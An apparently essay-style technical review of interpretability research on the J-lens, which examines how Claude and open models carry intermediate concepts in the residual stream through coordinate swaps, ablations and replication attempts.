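Sparse autoencoders learn their dictionary from the model's activations, whereas the J-lens takes its dictionary from the vocabulary. He and colleagues set a target of 50 active features for their Llama autoencoders, so the resulting count of about 50 doesn't mean that Llama has twice as many active concepts as Claude.

Other autoencoders control the number of active features with a penalty. In a common version, training minimises

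‖h − Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

where dᵢ are the dictionary vectors, aᵢ are their non-negative activations and λ is the sparsity penalty. The first term is the reconstruction error. Raising λ makes every active feature more costly, so fewer are active and the error grows.

Suppose four dictionary vectors are at right angles and the activation is the sum of 6, 3, 1 and 0.5 times those vectors. The best value of each aᵢ is then the original coefficient minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative.

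| Penalty λ | Active features | Squared length not reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 20% |
| 8 | 1 | 57% |

The activation is the same in every row, so a count of active features means little without the reconstruction error. That error, measured in squared length, may still not reflect how much the missing part affects the output.

The number of active vectors also depends on the size of the dictionary. In the three-coordinate example, accounting for at least 97% of h took two vectors before "web" was added to the dictionary and one afterwards. Adding vectors to a dictionary while keeping the existing ones can never worsen the best fit with a given number of active vectors. This isn't guaranteed for separately trained autoencoders, because a larger one may not contain all the vectors of a smaller one.

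Autoencoders can also help show what the J-space leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues took an autoencoder with a dictionary of a million features, projected the features through the J-lens, and checked whether each one's scores concentrated on a few tokens. After they excluded features that mainly promote the next word, the share that passed peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. Many of the features that didn't pass tracked details such as the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range in a citation. An autoencoder has to represent such details to rebuild the activation, which is one reason its counts and its share of the variance aren't comparable with those of the J-space.

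### Concepts without a single-token name

Every J-lens vector belongs to one token, so a concept whose name takes several tokens has no vector of its own. "Prompt injection" appears as two entries, and "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black". Such a concept may add two vectors to the count, one misleading vector, or none.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, argues that concepts and tokens very probably don't match one to one. For example, many models split numbers into separate digits, but a model that computes twenty-two as an intermediate result probably has a direction for it. The review treats the J-lens as a useful approximation to the model's working memory, but not as a canonical way to access it.

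Gurnee and colleagues tried two larger dictionaries. The first, the template lens, has a vector for each of about 12,700 common words, including words of several tokens. Each vector comes from the model's average activation just before it would output the word, adjusted for how activations normally vary. On questions with an unstated intermediate of one to four tokens, the J-lens recovered fewer intermediates as they got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length.

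The second, the oracle lens, trains another model to propose short phrases for each activation and then fits the activation with the phrases' vectors. In Claude Haiku 4.5, it explained 31% of the variance on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 10% limit for the J-space, because the researchers used a different model and first rescaled the activations so that all directions had about the same variance. But it is a reason not to treat either the 25 vectors or their small share of the variance as a fixed capacity of the residual stream.

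## Which part of the stream carries multi-step reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs a spider has. In a two-hop question like this one, the final answer depends on an intermediate answer that the prompt doesn't state. If the model answers immediately, it never writes "spider", so the residual stream has to carry the intermediate answer from the layers that compute it to the layers that use it.

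Li and colleagues had already found such intermediate results with the older logit lens. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they decoded the unstated entity from a model's middle layers, then changed the model's answer by patching the residual stream along the decoded directions.

### Why the second step can come too late

The depth at which the intermediate appears matters because of how transformers recall facts. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind uses the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model combines the two parts of the name at the token "Jordan". MLP layers then work like a lookup table and add facts about him to the stream, including ones the sentence doesn't need, such as "Chicago". The model retrieves the sport from there at the end of the sentence.

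A two-hop question needs two lookups in sequence. The model can't look up how many legs a spider has until the stream contains "spider", and a standard transformer runs its layers once per token, in a fixed order. Suppose layer 20 of a 32-layer model stores the number of legs, but "spider" doesn't appear in the stream until layer 25. The model then misses the fact, even though it could answer a direct question about spiders. It can still succeed if a later layer stores the same fact, or if the model writes "spider" in its output, because the word then passes through all the layers again.

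A correct answer doesn't prove that both lookups took place. The attribution graph for the Dallas question had a shortcut to "Austin" as well as the route through Texas, and a model with a strong enough shortcut wouldn't need the intermediate result. Decoding "spider" from the stream doesn't prove it either, because the model might not use that representation to produce its answer. A better test is to change the intermediate result and see whether the answer changes to match.

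### Exchanging spider for ant

Gurnee and colleagues ran this test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Let v_s be the J-lens vector for "spider" and v_t the one for "ant", and let V be the matrix with these two columns. The coordinate swap is

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h

c contains the amounts of v_s and v_t whose sum is closest to h, and σ swaps the two amounts. V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, as in the ablation formula.

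Suppose v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2.3, 0.4, 3). The part of h in the plane of v_s and v_t is (2.3, 0.4, 0) = 2v_s + 0.5v_t, so the coordinates are 2 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant". Exchanging them changes this part to 0.5v_s + 2v_t = (1.7, 1.6, 0), and the new activation is (1.7, 1.6, 3). The third entry, which stands for everything outside the plane, stays at 3.

Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler version:

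h_new = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

At each layer and position, the swap therefore moves the stream along a single direction, from "spider" towards "ant". The distance depends on how much larger the activation's "spider" coordinate was than its "ant" coordinate, so the swap changes nothing if the two are equal.

The researchers applied the swap at every token position and let the rest of the network run. The swap changed only the components in the plane of the two vectors. The model's most likely answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant, although the word "ant" does not appear in the prompt.

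Similar swaps changed decisions as well as facts. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme, and the model ended its own line with "coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended with "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. In another prompt, the model had to repeat or switch its previous choice between A and B, depending on whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. Swapping the directions for repeating and switching reversed the choice in both cases.

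### Fifty questions, and why some swaps fail

Gurnee and colleagues then tested 50 factual two-hop prompts with known intermediates. They swapped each true intermediate for a random one from the same category and counted a success when the answer implied by the replacement became the model's most likely output. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

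With one trial per prompt, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 40% to 67% for Haiku and from 56% to 81% for the other two, so the gap between the models may be due to chance. But chance can't explain the successes themselves, because the new answer has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary.

A failed swap doesn't necessarily mean the model bypassed the intermediate. Another experiment used prompts that named a country, month, animal or number and asked for a related fact. Only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength, and doubling the size of the change raised that to 101. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials, but number swaps never worked at normal strength.

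The failures occurred mainly where the activation had a low cosine similarity with the original concept's J-lens vector. This follows from the formula, because a small c_s leaves little to exchange. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for the number tokens.

Some swaps also fail because a name spans several tokens. In a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the J-lens vectors of the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" didn't change the answer. Swapping the template-lens vectors, which represent the whole names, changed it from "Russian" to "German". The success rates therefore depend on both the quality of the lens and the model's use of an intermediate.

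### Does the intermediate's vector already contain the answer?

The swap could also change the answer even if no later layer looked up the number of legs. If the J-lens vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", and the vector for "ant" overlaps with the one for "6", exchanging the animal vectors also partly exchanges the vectors for the answers.

Nanda describes a related possibility, using the example of asking for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The vector for "Paris" might be close to the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. The model could then detect something French and the request for a capital in parallel and add the two vectors, without identifying the country as a separate step. Swapping the "France" vector for another country's would still change the answer.

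Gurnee and colleagues tested this objection by swapping either the intermediates or the answers over different ranges of layers and comparing the depths at which the swaps took effect. Swapping "8" for "6" has an effect only where the stream contains more of one than of the other. If "8" were present wherever "spider" was, both swaps would start to work at the same depth. But among successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than the answer swap. In the layers between, changing the animal changed the answer but changing the number did not.

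Further evidence is that replacing "France" with "China" in prompts about the capital, main language and continent produced the correct answer for China each time. The vector for "China" might overlap somewhat with all three answers, but something in the later layers still has to select the right one for each prompt.

Together these results make a hidden answer an unlikely explanation for most of the successes on Claude. They don't rule it out for every pair of concepts, because the timing result is a median and covers only successful trials. They also don't show that the J-lens vectors are the only part of the stream that carries the intermediate.

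### Splitting an independently built probe

To find out how much the rest of the stream contributes, Gurnee and colleagues first had to represent each intermediate without using the lens. To represent "China", for example, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. The result, which they call a probe, contains whatever the stream consistently holds when the model has inferred China, including parts unrelated to the word.

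Each probe was split into a J-space part, made of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10–15% of the probe's variance. In 90 two-hop prompts, each part was then swapped separately with the corresponding part of the probe for a different intermediate.

The earlier experiment on concept vectors used the same design. The model's task was to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The vectors came from activations recorded just before the model answered requests to talk about each concept.

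| | Two-hop answers | Naming a chosen item |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The implied answer is the top output | The new item is among the top five outputs |
| J-space share of the variance | 10–15% | 6–7% |
| Swapping the J-lens vectors for the words themselves | 60% | 88% |
| Swapping the J-space part | 61% | 59% |
| Swapping the remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Swapping the remainder with the J-space coordinates clamped | 6% | 0% |

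In the two-hop test, the J-space part had more than twice the success rate of the remainder, despite its much smaller share of the variance. It did no better than the J-lens vector for the single word, so the other vectors in the decomposition apparently added little. (The 61% and 28% are success rates from separate experiments, not shares of one total.)

The remainder swap's 28% success rate is still substantial. The remainder may influence the answer directly, or later layers may detect the new concept in it and write that concept's J-lens vectors into the stream. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers repeated the swap while clamping the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from an unmodified run. The success rate fell to 6%, which suggests that most of the remainder's effect passes through the J-space.

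Besides blocking this route, though, the clamp may preserve a competing signal. The original intermediate was active in the unmodified run, so the clamped coordinates may still encode "China" while the swapped remainder encodes "France". The result would then show that the J-space has the stronger effect on the answer when the two parts conflict, which doesn't quite show that the remainder has no route of its own to the answer.

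The 59% and 5% in the naming test come from changes of equal magnitude. This favours the J-space part, because the remainder of a vector with a J-space share of 6–7% is naturally nearly four times as long. But equal scaling alone doesn't explain the gap. In a related test, the researchers added the concepts to the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought, and the remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

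### How a small share can have a large effect

Variance and effect don't match partly because variance is measured in squared length, while later layers compute weighted sums of the stream's coordinates, which scale with length. A part with 12% of the variance has about 35% of the vector's length.

A vector's effect also depends on how strongly later layers respond to it. Gurnee and colleagues measured this response with the MLP gain. They passed a vector of length 1 through the next layer's MLP and divided the length of the output by the median output length for random directions. The gain of J-lens vectors was near 1 in the first third of the network, rose to about 10 in the middle layers and fell again near the output. The output directions of individual neurons had a gain near 1 throughout the network.

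If the J-space part has 12% of a vector's variance and a gain of 10, and the remainder has a gain of 1, their lengths are 0.35 and 0.94 of the whole vector's length. The MLP's responses are then roughly 3.5 and 0.94, so the smaller part produces almost four times the response. This calculation is illustrative, because an MLP is nonlinear and the remainder isn't a random direction. The researchers measured each vector on its own, and note that the gain in a real run may depend on what else the stream contains.

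In the middle layers, the weights of individual neurons also tend to match J-lens vectors. For each neuron, the researchers searched for the closest match to its weights in a pool that was half J-lens vectors and half weight vectors of neurons in adjacent layers. The closest match was a J-lens vector for about 15% of neurons in the early layers and 60–65% in the middle ones. Some attention heads also copy J-lens vectors from one position to another more strongly and accurately than they copy other directions. A concept in the J-space can therefore reach many later components, even if it accounts for little of the activation's variance.

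### How much of this is built into the lens

A gain above 1 is partly expected, because the J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the output. The next MLP contributes to that effect, so directions it amplifies will tend to have more weight in the J-lens vectors.

Random directions are a weak control for this. A stricter control would pass random vectors, instead of token vectors, backwards through the averaged Jacobian. The resulting directions would have a similar average influence on the final layer but wouldn't correspond to any word. If their gain were also about 10, the measurement would reflect general influence rather than a special role for nameable concepts.

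The selection of J-lens vectors explains the naming results better than the reasoning results. By construction, adding the vector for "ant" should make the model more likely to say "ant" across many contexts, but nothing in the construction favours "6" when the prompt asks about legs. The timing test is also evidence that selection doesn't fully explain the reasoning results, because the vectors for intermediates and answers have the same built-in advantage but take effect at different depths.

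Logit-lens directions are another useful comparison because they come straight from the unembedding matrix, without any measurement of influence at middle layers. Li and colleagues could redirect answers with them. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, swaps along J-lens vectors succeeded substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens directions. On two-hop questions, ablating the J-lens vector for an intermediate answer also changed the output distribution about twice as much as ablating the logit-lens direction. The J-lens might find the right direction more accurately, or it might just find more influential directions.

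The clamp is more exposed to this objection. Holding a couple of dozen influential directions at their old values could suppress many kinds of change, whatever concept those directions represent. Clamping equally influential directions for an unrelated concept would show how much of the drop from 28% to 6% is specific to the original concept. So the evidence that these vectors carry intermediate results is fairly strong, but the evidence that the rest of the stream doesn't is weaker.

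### An arithmetic problem with two intermediates

Arithmetic allows a stricter check on the order of the steps, because each intermediate result has a definite value. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. The intermediate results are 21 (4 + 17) and 42 (21 * 2).

None of the three numbers was prominent in the lens during the first third of the network. They then rose together, but reached the top of the readout in the order of the calculation's steps. At the final token, 21 came first, at about 71% of the network's depth, then 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last few layers.

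The researchers confirmed these depths without the lens. They averaged activations over many prompts in which an intermediate had its true value and over many in which it had a different value, then added the difference between the two averages to the stream at one layer. Changing 21 altered the answer at around 71% of the depth but had no effect much earlier or later. Changing 42 worked at about 79%, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

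This is direct evidence that an intermediate result can arrive too late to affect the answer. Once later layers have used 21 to compute 42, changing 21 makes no difference.

The researchers used coordinate swaps on Sonnet 4.5 to test how the later steps use each value, exchanging the J-lens vectors across the upper half of the network.

| Swap | Answer if the later steps use the new value | Result |
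|---|---|---|
| 21 to 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| 42 to 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| "doubled" to "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 7 to another number | Depends on the number | The implied answer becomes more likely, but 49 stays on top |
| 4 or 17 to another number | Depends on the number | Almost no effect |

The number 63 leads to a different answer depending on which intermediate it replaces. This is hard to explain if the vector for 63 simply pushes the model towards a fixed output.

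Swapping out 4 or 17 has almost no effect, so the model seems to compute the first sum outside the J-space and place only the result in it. In an attribution graph with J-lens vectors as its nodes, most of the influence on the answer flowed through the parts of the activations that those vectors didn't explain. The J-space may therefore hold several of the intermediate results, while the rest of the stream holds much of what the model needs to compute them.

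### A partial replication on Qwen

Anthropic invited several outside experts to respond to these findings and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda's review includes a replication he did with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B.

The replication team built its lens from 25 text samples instead of 1,000. The small sample probably matters little, because Gurnee and colleagues found that their own lens outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as ten samples. Swaps had a weak positive effect when the Qwen model named an item. The team also replicated the finding that the model uses English intermediates when processing prompts written in other languages.

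The results on multi-step reasoning were much less favourable. In two-hop factual recall, swapping the intermediate seemed at first to have a weak effect, but a closer look showed that swapping the answer directly worked better throughout. This is expected if the intermediate's vector acts through its overlap with the answer's. The experiments on planned rhymes and arithmetic did not replicate.

Nanda suggests that the factual questions were too easy. The team was limited to questions that Qwen could answer without written reasoning, and some of these involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be closely related. He thinks the other failures may reflect the experimenters' mistakes or the model's weaker abilities.

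He is still convinced that models store intermediate variables in a kind of working memory. He finds the arithmetic sequence in Opus particularly persuasive because a method that doesn't use the lens identified the same layers. But he expects the J-lens's errors to matter more for interventions than for reading, because a swap based on an inaccurate vector moves only part of the concept and also adds the error to the stream.

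The replication supports using the lens to find concepts in another model, but it doesn't confirm the two-hop result. The strongest evidence that J-lens vectors carry intermediate steps still comes from Claude models, whose internal activations outside researchers can't examine. The most useful next test would be a harder set of two-hop questions on an open model, with the answer swap as a baseline.

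### Models that repeat their layers

In looped transformers such as Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125, an intermediate result that appears late in one pass through the layers is available to the early layers in the next, so the model has another opportunity to do the second lookup. This raises the question of whether the intermediate result stays in the same part of the stream from one pass to the next.

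Wang and Reid examined this with the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", where the unstated intermediate step is Italy. They first verified separately that the activations at two layers contained the concept of Italy. They then used a Jacobian lens to carry the activation from the earlier layer to the later one and checked whether "Italy" was still readable.

In Qwen 3.6 27B, the conventional model used for comparison, "Italy" remained readable across a distance of 39 layers. The lens predicted the later activation as a whole poorly, with a cosine similarity of only 0.19 to the actual state. The readable concept therefore depended on a small set of directions whose effects stayed consistent across prompts. This shows that Qwen's stream can contain the intermediate answer to a two-hop question, but not that the model needs it.

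In Ouro, the lens carried "Italy" to the end of a single pass. From the second pass to the third, the concept disappeared from the prediction, even though the cosine similarity was higher than in Qwen, at 0.31 to 0.45. Ouro's training makes the state at the end of each pass directly readable as output tokens. Wang and Reid conclude that each pass converts its results into this form, and the next pass rebuilds the intermediate concept from it. An intervention must continue through all the remaining passes, or the next pass tends to restore the original content.

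Huginn carries the concept forward from one repetition to the next. Interventions in this model worked only within about two repetitions of where the lens read the result. In tests of verbal report, changing content that Huginn had computed itself altered its words in 98% of trials, but it never reported a concept that the researchers had added (0 of 97). Ouro could report added concepts. A direction that steers existing content is therefore not always enough to introduce new content.

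Wang and Reid also found that one of their ablations had no effect when they removed a single direction but did when they removed ten. A concept may therefore occupy more of the stream than the one vector the lens assigns to its name.

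## What a model can still do when its active concept vectors are removed

The swaps in the previous section changed one chosen concept at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports a broader test, in which the researchers removed the most active J-lens vectors, whatever they stood for, and measured which abilities Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept.

### How the ablation works

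Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position, over a range of layers, and set the stream's projection onto each of them to zero. The ten vectors differ from position to position, so the deleted subspace varies too. If a layer inside the range writes a deleted concept back into the stream, the next ablation can delete it again.

The researchers kept the vectors for the ten tokens that the model was most likely to output in an unmodified run. Removing these vectors might only prevent the model from outputting an answer that it had worked out correctly. In the question about the animal that spins webs, for example, they removed the vector for "spider" but kept the one for "8" because it is a likely output.

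The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation cover different ranges of layers. The control removes random directions over the medium range. It may change the activation too little for a fair comparison, because the ablation picks vectors that the activation projects onto strongly, and the paper doesn't describe rescaling the two changes to the same size.

A related experiment did compare the ablation with other perturbations of the same size. The researchers removed the ten strongest vectors between 38% and 54% of the network's depth while the model described its own stream of consciousness. The descriptions became detached and mechanical, but the other perturbations had little effect. The quality of short stories fell only slightly under the same ablation. Removing more vectors or ablating later layers tended to make responses incoherent, so some failures under heavy ablation could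 come from general damage to the model.

### Ordinary text and fourteen tasks

Without ablation, Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of the two-hop questions correctly. Heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to near zero.

The ablation harmed ordinary text prediction much less. On documents similar to pretraining data, it changed the model's predictions only slightly at most positions. The larger changes occurred where the next word depended on something the model had to infer from context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In those places, the ablated model still gave a plausible but more generic continuation.

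Gurnee and colleagues found a similar contrast when they disrupted the J-space in another way. They zeroed the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and accurately between positions. In the most affected layers, only 67% of the top 25 words in the lens readout stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they zeroed random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. But the model reported a concept the researchers had implanted only 9% of the time, down from 54%, and zeroing random heads caused no such drop.

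The main comparison covered fourteen tasks, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as a reference.

| Task | What the model has to do | Sonnet 4.5 after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose the answer to an exam question from a list | At or near its normal score |
| Odd-one-out | Pick the item that doesn't belong | At or near its normal score |
| SQuAD | Extract an answer from a given passage | At or near its normal score |
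| Sentiment | Classify the attitude of a text | At or near its normal score |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable | At or near its normal score |
| Two-hop questions | Infer an unstated intermediate and recall a fact about it | Well below normal Haiku 4.5 |
| TriviaQA | Answer a trivia question without options | Well below normal Haiku 4.5 |
| Analogy | Complete an analogy | Well below normal Haiku 4.5 |
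| Caesar cipher | Decode text whose letters have all been shifted | Well below normal Haiku 4.5 |
| Summarisation | Write a summary | Well below normal Haiku 4.5 |
| Translation | Translate a text | Well below normal Haiku 4.5 |
| Sonnet | Write a sonnet | Well below normal Haiku 4.5 |
| GSM8K, direct | Solve a word problem without writing out the steps | More affected than with written steps |
| GSM8K, written steps | Solve a word problem step by step | Less affected than direct answers |

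The first five results hold even under heavy ablation, which is good evidence that the model can still read and understand a good deal of text. In all five tasks, however, the answer is a choice from a small set or a phrase in the prompt, while most of the impaired tasks require the model to produce an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. The two groups of tasks therefore differ in answer format as well as in the kind of thinking involved.

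### Why multiple-choice knowledge survives and free recall suffers

The ablation lowers performance on TriviaQA but not on MMLU, though both test factual knowledge. The paper lists "factual recall" among the abilities that survive and "recall" among those that suffer. In its summary of the research, Anthropic says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space, which is hard to reconcile with the drop on TriviaQA.

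One possible explanation is that recognising an answer is easier than generating it. Suppose that after ablation, the right answer still has a 99% chance of scoring higher than any given wrong answer, and that these chances are independent. It then outscores all three wrong options in a multiple-choice question 97% of the time, but outscores 100 wrong answers only 37% of the time. The same partial damage could therefore barely affect multiple-choice accuracy while severely reducing accuracy in free recall. The wording of the options may also help the model retrieve the answer.

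An experimenter could test this by asking the same questions with and without the four answer options. In a third version, the model wouldn't see the options, but the experimenter would compare only its scores for those four answers. If accuracy recovered in this version, having fewer competing answers would be enough to explain the difference. If accuracy recovered only when the options were visible, the recovery would depend on the model reading them.

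The ablation might also damage the answer. In a multiple-choice test, the output can be a single letter, which will nearly always be among the ten most likely next tokens and therefore exempt. A trivia answer such as "Tchaikovsky" takes several tokens, and the later ones may not be among the ten most likely when the model starts the name. If the model retrieves the answer while still reading the question, the most likely next tokens at that position may be ordinary words, so the answer's vector would not be exempt.

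Removing a concept vector can have different effects at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 prompts that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. Removing the "France" vector between 75% and 92% of the network's depth made the model less likely to name France when asked for the country. Removing it between 38% and 54% made almost no difference. The late vector seems to help the model say the word, so an ablation that includes late layers could reduce recall scores even if the model had retrieved the fact. Repeating the TriviaQA ablation without removing the vectors for any token of the correct answer or its spelling variants, at any position, would show how much of the drop comes from this effect.

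Finally, some trivia questions may require an intermediate step. To answer "Which river flows through the city that hosted the 1900 Olympics?", for example, the model may first have to identify Paris. If this were the main cause, accuracy would fall mainly on questions that describe their subject instead of naming it. Sorting the existing TriviaQA results this way would test the explanation without new ablations.

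These explanations are compatible, and the published comparison can't separate them. I find damage to the answer vectors especially plausible, because the exemption protects a letter or a one-word label much better than a name.

### Why written reasoning is more robust

GSM8K allows a cleaner comparison because the model solves the same problems with and without writing out its reasoning. Its accuracy was substantially more robust to the ablation when it wrote out its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

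In the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, a model that answers directly computes 21 and 42 internally, and the ablation can remove their vectors before later layers use them. If the model writes "21", it can read the number back from the text, and the next step takes only one operation, doubling it.

The exemption also favours written reasoning. When the model is about to write an intermediate result such as "21", that number is one of its most likely outputs, so the ablation leaves its vector alone. During a direct answer, 21 is an unlikely output, so the ablation can remove its vector. Some of the robustness of written reasoning may therefore come from the design of the ablation. One could measure how much by putting the correct intermediate results in the prompt and asking for a direct final answer, so that the model has the numbers in the text without having written them under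 the exemption.

### The same information in two kinds of task

The fourteen tasks differ in many ways besides their dependence on J-lens vectors. For a closer comparison, Gurnee and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only what they asked the model to do with it.

The first experiment used eight passages whose language was clear but never stated. The researchers swapped the vector for that language with the vector for another language at the question's tokens. When they swapped "Spanish" and "French" for a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French. Its answer for a famous author in the passage's language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, its word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency before the euro from the peseta to the franc. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected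 when the researchers had inserted a French sentence.

The second experiment used eleven passages with lines of a fixed width. To continue such a passage, the model needs an estimate of how many characters fit on a line. The researchers swapped the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties at every position. When the model was asked for the width of a line, its answer changed from 46 to 65. When it was asked only for the first letter of the number, its answer changed from F to S, although it never wrote the number. When it continued the passage, its line breaks stayed in the same place.

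| Task | Is the concept in the J-lens readout? | Does the answer follow the swap? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | Yes |
| Give an author, greeting or currency | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage in its language | Yes | Rarely or never |
| Detect a sentence in another language | Yes | Rarely or never |
| State the line width | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of the line width | Yes, at the most positions | Yes |
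| Break the line at the right width | Almost never | No |

The language result shows that a concept can be active without affecting a task. "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates in all four language tasks, but its vector at the question tokens determined the answer in only two of them. The model can probably continue in Spanish by using the passage, since every word there is a clue to the language and the swap left the passage unchanged.

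For the same reason, detecting the French sentence is a weaker test. The passage still contained the contrast between the two languages. Even swapping "Spanish" and "French" at every position would have left one sentence in a different language from the rest.

In the line-width experiment, the model broke its lines correctly while the number was almost absent from the readout. The failed swap adds little further evidence, because a swap has almost no effect when neither concept is active. The network must represent the width in some other form, and it produces the J-lens vector for the number when a question requires it.

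The same happened with other properties. For example, the model correctly continued a past-tense passage without "past" appearing in the readout, but "past" did appear when the researchers asked it when the events took place.

The samples are small. Even if all eight language passages gave the same result, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be 63% to 100%. With eleven passages, the lower limit would be about 72%. These samples are enough to show a large difference between the tasks, but not to show that continuation never depends on the language vector.

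### The problem with calling the surviving tasks automatic

Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that don't need the J-space automatic, by analogy with things people do without deliberate attention. They also suggest that automaticity in a language model could be defined as independence from the J-space. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks survive the ablation is true whatever the experiment finds. Translation, for example, counts as non-automatic only because the model failed at it after the ablation.

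A falsifiable claim needs a separate criterion for classifying tasks, applied before the ablation. People could rate the tasks without seeing the results, or researchers could measure how well the model performs each task while doing a second one. The paper suggests that the model needs the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context specifies. This fits the question about the first letter of the line width. But the researchers say they can't yet predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space, and that they chose tasks for which the distinction seemed clear.

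A task that survives the ablation may still depend on J-lens vectors. Classifying sentiment and naming a passage's language both require the model to report something it has inferred, yet sentiment classification survived the ablation, while the language answer changed to match the swap. The exemption for likely outputs may well explain this difference, because it lets labels such as "positive" and "negative" keep their vectors. The ablation also removes only ten vectors per position, while the median number active in the middle layers is around 25.

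A task can depend on a vector at one depth but not at another. In the experiment with the 63 implied concepts, the researchers also asked the model to name something other than the implied concept. Removing the "France" vector at 38–54% of the depth made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake, although the same ablation had barely affected its ability to name France when asked. A change of the same size that removed another country's vector had a much smaller effect. The model apparently uses the early vector to avoid the word but doesn't need it to say the word.

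We can therefore say that a task depends on certain vectors in certain layers under a certain intervention. If we call the task automatic, we also make a claim about what explains that result.

### Attempts on open models

An independent project, *JLence*, tried to reproduce the selective effect on models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and didn't find it. The project followed a blog post's description of the method instead of the original code.

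In the two smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, removing the active J-lens vectors separately at each position throughout the answer left reasoning the same or improved it. This was partly because the ablation stopped the models from writing blanks for the reader to fill in. Removing the same number of random directions did at least as much damage.

For Google's Gemma-2-9b-it, the project used a fixed subspace of 40 directions between layers 15 and 32 and compared it with a matched random subspace.

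| Directions removed from Gemma-2-9b-it | Drop in multi-step reasoning | Drop in tasks the project calls automatic |
|---|---|---|
| 40 main directions of the J-lens vectors | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| 40 random directions | 31.8% | 42.9% |

The author concludes that the ablation wasn't selective, because reasoning fell almost equally in both conditions. The table does show a hint of selectivity, since removing the J-lens directions hurt reasoning about twice as much as the automatic tasks, and removing random directions did the reverse. But I think this is weak evidence. Removing just 40 random directions from a stream of 3,584 dimensions caused a surprisingly large drop of 42.9%, which suggests the test is noisy or the ablation causes a lot of general damage.

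The language swap gave a clearer negative result. In both Qwen models and Gemma, it changed the stated language from Spanish to French, as in Claude, but it also made these models continue the Spanish passage in French. Replacing "France" with "China" in Gemma caused a similar problem. The model gave the Chinese capital, language, continent and currency for France, but it also named Beijing as the capital of Germany. The vectors influenced these models, but their effects were much broader than the intended concept.

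The author suggests that selectivity may appear only in larger models. The methods also differed, especially for Gemma, where the ablation used a fixed subspace that doesn't change as the active concepts change from one position to the next. The project's example command for this ablation averages the Jacobian over only eight fragments of 16 tokens, compared with 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens for Claude. Repeating the per-position ablation on a larger open model, with the original code and random changes of equal size for comparison, would help separate the effect of scale from these differences in method.

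## Localised and distributed representations in factual recall

Researchers disagree about whether a language model stores a fact in one place or across the network, and partly about what counts as a place. A place can be a few layers or attention heads, a few neurons, or a few directions in the residual stream, and the same fact can look localised in one of these senses and distributed in another.

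### Layers, neurons and directions

Suppose the stream has a direction that represents basketball. When the model reads the name of a basketball player, five MLP layers each add 0.2 along that direction. In each layer, 1,000 neurons contribute 0.0002 each. The stream's projection onto the direction reaches 1, and a later layer can read it in a single step.

The fact lies along one direction but depends on five layers and 5,000 neurons. Removing the direction deletes the whole fact, removing one layer deletes 20% of it, and removing one neuron deletes 0.02%. An experimenter who ablated neurons one at a time would conclude that the model doesn't store the fact anywhere.

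A direction can also involve every coordinate of the stream. In a 4,096-dimensional unit vector with equal entries, each coordinate accounts for 0.024% of the squared length.

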